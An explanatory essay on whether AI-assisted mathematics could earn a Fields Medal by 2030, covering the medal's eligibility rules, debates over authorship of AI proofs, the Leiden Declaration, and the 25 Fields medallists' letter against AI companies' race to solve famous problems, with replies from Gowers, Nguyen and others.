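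A candidate's 40th birthday must not fall before 1 January in the year of the congress, so anyone born before 1990 will be too old in 2030. The Union's Executive Committee appoints a prize committee to choose the medallists. It must choose at least two, with a strong preference for four, and consider how well they represent different fields of mathematics. The Union announces who chairs the committee but keeps the other members' names secret until the congress.

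These rules can exclude someone whose work is clearly good enough. Andrew Wiles completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, at 41. The theorem is that a cube can't be the sum of two cubes of positive whole numbers, and the same is true of every higher power. Wiles was too old for the medal, so in 1998 the Union gave him a special silver plaque instead.

The International Mathematical Union's Fields Medal page doesn't mention programs, companies or teams, but it is fairly safe to infer that the rules exclude AI. The age limit is based on birthdays, which makes sense only for people, and every medal since 1936 has gone to an individual. The Union's *Statutes for the Chern Medal Award* reserve that medal for "an individual" and use the phrase "living, natural persons", which the Fields Medal page does not. In legal language, a natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company.

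### What "jointly win" could mean

Each Fields Medal goes to one person, so a group cannot share one. Two collaborators could each receive a medal at the same congress, but this is less likely because the committee must consider different fields. A joint win by AI and mathematicians could therefore only mean a medal for a person whose work depended heavily on AI.

| The person's role | Example from 2026 | Difficulty for a committee |
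|---|---|---|
| Guided a model to a proof | Alpöge and Claude on the Riemann hypothesis | Finding out how much of the strategy came from the person |
| Developed ideas that a model may have built on | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa on fluid blowup | The AI proof uses a different mechanism |
| Turned a model's proof into a theory | The joint paper on problem 1196 | Eight people share the credit |
| Used a model as an assistant | Bloom, Sawin and colleagues on sums and products | The AI's share may be too small to call the win joint |

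The examples illustrate the roles and are not a list of candidates, since some of these people will be over the age limit in 2030. Guiding a model to a famous proof seems closest to Luong's wording, but Castelvecchi quotes only one sentence from him about the medal, and it doesn't specify the kind of partnership.

The "promise of future achievement" is harder to judge for someone who works with AI. If a mathematician proves a great theorem with a model's help, a committee can't easily tell whether later successes would come from the mathematician or from the next model. In 2030 the committee can still look at work most candidates did before these models existed, but younger candidates at later congresses may have little such work.

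The lack of new concepts in AI proofs need not rule out a Fields Medal. Jacob Tsimerman, who had searched for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, won one of the 2026 medals. In Plus Maths' *The Fields Medals 2026* (2026), he calls number theorists "the pickpockets of mathematics" because they need methods from other areas to solve their problems. According to the article, his own prize-winning work took a technique from mathematical logic. The unit distance proof also took a tool from another area. However, a medal rewards a body of work, so a single proof would have to be exceptionally important to earn one.

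Some forecasts, such as Litt's bet about how good the papers that AI tools write on their own will be by 2030, concern only the quality of the mathematics. Litt could lose his bet without any AI-assisted work winning a medal. Luong's hope for a joint medal requires models that can produce work of the highest standard and a person whose contribution to that work is large enough to recognize. Rapid progress could even make a joint medal less likely, because the more a model does without help, the less a person contributes that could merit a medal.

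The International Mathematical Union has other prizes that might suit such work. The Chern Medal has no age limit. The Abacus Medal might suit someone who builds a system for proving theorems, since the Union's *Statutes IMU Abacus Medal* describe it as continuing an earlier prize for the mathematical aspects of information science. The Union established the Chern Medal in 2007 and the Abacus Medal in 2019, so it could also create a prize for work done with AI.

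### Who signs an AI proof

To reward a person, a committee has to know who did the work, and the papers don't always make this clear. OpenAI signs its mathematical papers as a company, as it did with the unit distance proof, which doesn't identify an individual. Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026), but Claude can't receive the medal.

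A week after the unit distance announcement, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) raised a practical problem with company authorship. When someone quickly improves a new result, the two papers often become one. If that happened with Sawin's improved exponent, the blogger could think of no better author list than "Sawin and OpenAI". The blogger suggests that a company should be an author only while its model is for internal use. Once the model is released, the blogger would treat it as a tool, so researchers who use it should disclose what it did but needn't list the company, even if they wrote only one prompt.

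This rule is easy to apply, but it can give a person credit for an idea that came from a model. The rule would make Price the sole author of the first proof of problem 1196, although he contributed only the prompt.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) takes a firmer position. It grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, where about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists discussed how machines were changing mathematical research. Sixteen people then spent eight months writing the text, which they released on 2 June 2026. At least one of them, Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team, works with AI.

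The declaration says that "credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community". It holds human authors alone responsible for a paper's correctness and citations, even where a model wrote the argument. Authors should describe their use of AI in a separate section, actively search for the sources that made the result possible, and say so if they can't identify them all. The declaration also says that results should appear in peer-reviewed publications, with press releases and blog posts only as a supplement.

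One reason to reserve authorship for people is that an author has to answer for mistakes. A person whose proof turns out to be wrong can correct or withdraw it and may lose some reputation, whereas a model has no reputation of its own to protect. Another reason is that naming a model as an author can hide the people whose work it used. The unit distance answer, for example, left out earlier work that the model may have used.

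Some mathematicians didn't sign the declaration because they think an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. Michael Harris, who helped write the declaration, responds in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* that the passage on authorship is a political statement and doesn't follow from a universal definition of an author. If he is right, the question is which convention has better effects. Listing a model as an author shows readers where the argument came from, but a clear disclosure can do the same while leaving a person responsible.

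The Union endorsed the declaration. Its vice president, Ulrike Tillmann, wrote that mathematics "is, and should always remain, a profoundly human endeavour". This makes it unlikely that the Union will open the medal to AI systems by 2030, though it doesn't change the rules.

Mathematicians now disclose AI use much more often. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, so most acknowledgements were for smaller tasks. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine. These figures don't measure use directly, and some of the increase may come from authors who were already using AI and began to say so, perhaps because of the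 Leiden Declaration.

Disclosure can't settle every dispute about credit. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, summarizes Buckmaster's written account of the days before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. According to Buckmaster, Bubeck proposed on 6 September that he write up the result as sole author, leaving out Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. Torres also quotes Olga Holtz, a Berkeley mathematician, who points out that a check in Lean "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit".

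### The declaration by 25 Fields medallists

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration against the way AI companies use mathematics. Tao, who signed it, posted the text on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The other signatories include Donaldson, Scholze, Viazovska and Yu Deng, who had won a medal that summer.

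The medallists accept that LLMs can solve major open problems in many fields. They also write that AI could enhance and accelerate real mathematical study, and that their profession will have to adapt. They object to companies racing to solve famous problems as a test of how capable their models are. They argue that this harms mathematics because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of understanding.

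A proxy is something people measure because it usually goes along with what they really want. An exam mark, for instance, is a proxy for knowing a subject. If a pupil gets the answers in advance, the mark stays high but is no longer a good measure of the pupil's knowledge. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable proxy for new insight, because people could find one only by developing new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas, often for years, until students could learn them from a textbook.

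The medallists complain that companies rush to announce their models' solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. They add that AI's ideas will never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to develop them. By quickly settling whether statements are true or false, AI could also use up the problems on which students and researchers build their skills.

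Hu and Yu (2026) report in *菲尔兹奖得主质疑AI“剧透”数学的背后*, an article from China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that Tao has described the harm as a kind of "spoiler". They also quote Wang Chuanbiao of the Communication University of China, who considers the methods people developed during 350 years of work on Fermat's Last Theorem more valuable than the answer.

Ten weeks after the declaration, mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that they knew to be correct but whose strategy nobody could explain, an example of what the medallists had feared. Problem 1196 is more hopeful, because an AI proof led to several new theorems within weeks. But the theorems came only after specialists had worked through the proof, so the case also supports the medallists' point that AI's ideas need willing mathematicians.

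The declaration calls for urgent action but doesn't set out specific rules for companies or mathematicians. Tao regretted that there had been no time for a wider consultation like the one in Leiden. Even so, more than 7,400 researchers endorsed the declaration within days, more than had signed the Leiden Declaration in over three months, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

Tao's position had changed over the summer. He had worked with Google DeepMind, organized a workshop that OpenAI paid for and appeared in one of the company's promotional videos. *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) quotes him as saying that the situation had since "deteriorated markedly". Tao doesn't regret his earlier efforts to promote AI in mathematics, but he now thinks that companies care more about racing to build powerful autonomous systems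 than about those systems' value to society.

The signatories may also influence who wins the medal. The International Mathematical Union lists nine of them as members of past prize committees, including Alessio Figalli in 2026. A tenth, Ngô Bảo Châu, withdrew from the 2026 committee because of a conflict of interest. Signing the declaration doesn't commit anyone to vote against work done with AI, but a committee that shared the declaration's priorities would probably prefer someone who had explained an AI proof to someone who had only obtained one.

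### Replies to the medallists

Gowers, who won the medal in 1998, didn't sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he agrees that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between these are always 6. He noticed that taking gaps n times in the sequence of nth powers always gives n!. This didn't prove the theorem, but it helped him understand polynomials when he studied them later.

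Gowers disagrees that understanding is the primary goal for everyone. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, while others mainly want to understand and value problems because working on them helps. He thinks there are mathematicians at every point between these two attitudes, and he doesn't want to tell many of them, himself included, that their attitude is wrong. He still agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. OpenAI gives him free and early access to some models, but he says it has never paid him.

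Other critics accept the medallists' view of understanding but doubt that mathematicians have lived up to it. Zibrowius (2026), a professor in Düsseldorf, argues in *Disgusted by AI?* that mathematicians have always valued being first to prove a theorem more than explaining a known proof well, and that AI companies have only taken this culture to its extreme. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, makes a related argument in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Universities judge young mathematicians by their lists of publications, he writes, so it would be strange to blame machines for producing results efficiently. He thinks the medallists missed a chance to push for different rewards. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, disputes the medallists' claim that the profession nurtures its students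 and ideas with great care.

These critics identify a real inconsistency, but it doesn't refute the argument about proxies. When only people could prove hard theorems, whoever proved one first usually had to understand something new, so rewarding the first proof also rewarded understanding. AI has weakened that connection. If the medallists are right about the goal, mathematicians now have more reason to change what they reward, as Doğan wants.

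Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, rejects more of the declaration. In his reply, which Proofs and Prompts published beside Doğan's, he argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and people routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't studied. He would therefore add machine-made proofs to the mathematical toolkit once a computer has checked them. He also compares solving famous problems to finding a ship's longitude, which was once a celebrated challenge and is now easy with satellite navigation.

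The comparison with the classification of finite simple groups is only partly convincing. Perhaps no single person knows that whole proof, but people wrote its parts and understood them as they wrote. That isn't true of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nguyen argues more convincingly that a theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof well.

### Mathematicians who welcome the tools

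Some mathematicians value AI mainly for what it helps them learn. Bin Dong told Hu and Yu that AI makes it much quicker to study an unfamiliar technique, which used to mean finding an expert or spending a long time with the literature. He thinks people have explored only a small part of mathematics, so faster solutions will reveal new structures and lead to more good questions. But he also thinks the pressure is shifting to the people who have to evaluate and digest the results, and says there is no good solution yet.

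Dong thinks companies work on mathematics to improve their models, not only for publicity. A program can check a formal proof automatically, so a model can repeatedly attempt a problem, receive a mark and correct its mistakes. The Leiden Declaration gives the same explanation but is more critical, because companies may sell the improved models for purposes such as warfare and mass surveillance.

Ilka Agricola, who chairs the Union's Committee on Publishing, told Scientific American that AI can be "extremely useful and helpful" if people use it responsibly. But she said this benefit was becoming small compared with "the huge mess around it", as journals received more AI proofs than they could check. Some younger mathematicians went further. In August Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, called for a boycott of AI for proving new theorems, and Max Weinreich of Baruch College argued for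 total opposition to AI in mathematics. A complete boycott is unlikely, according to Quanta Magazine, because many mathematicians, perhaps most, are coming to rely on the models for their research.

Coda Story reports that Tsimerman announced his move to OpenAI a few hours after receiving his medal in Philadelphia, which angered at least one colleague. He had written extensively about his fear that AI could lead to everyone's death. Gowers names him as another mathematician who didn't sign the medallists' declaration, and says their attitudes to mathematics are very similar.
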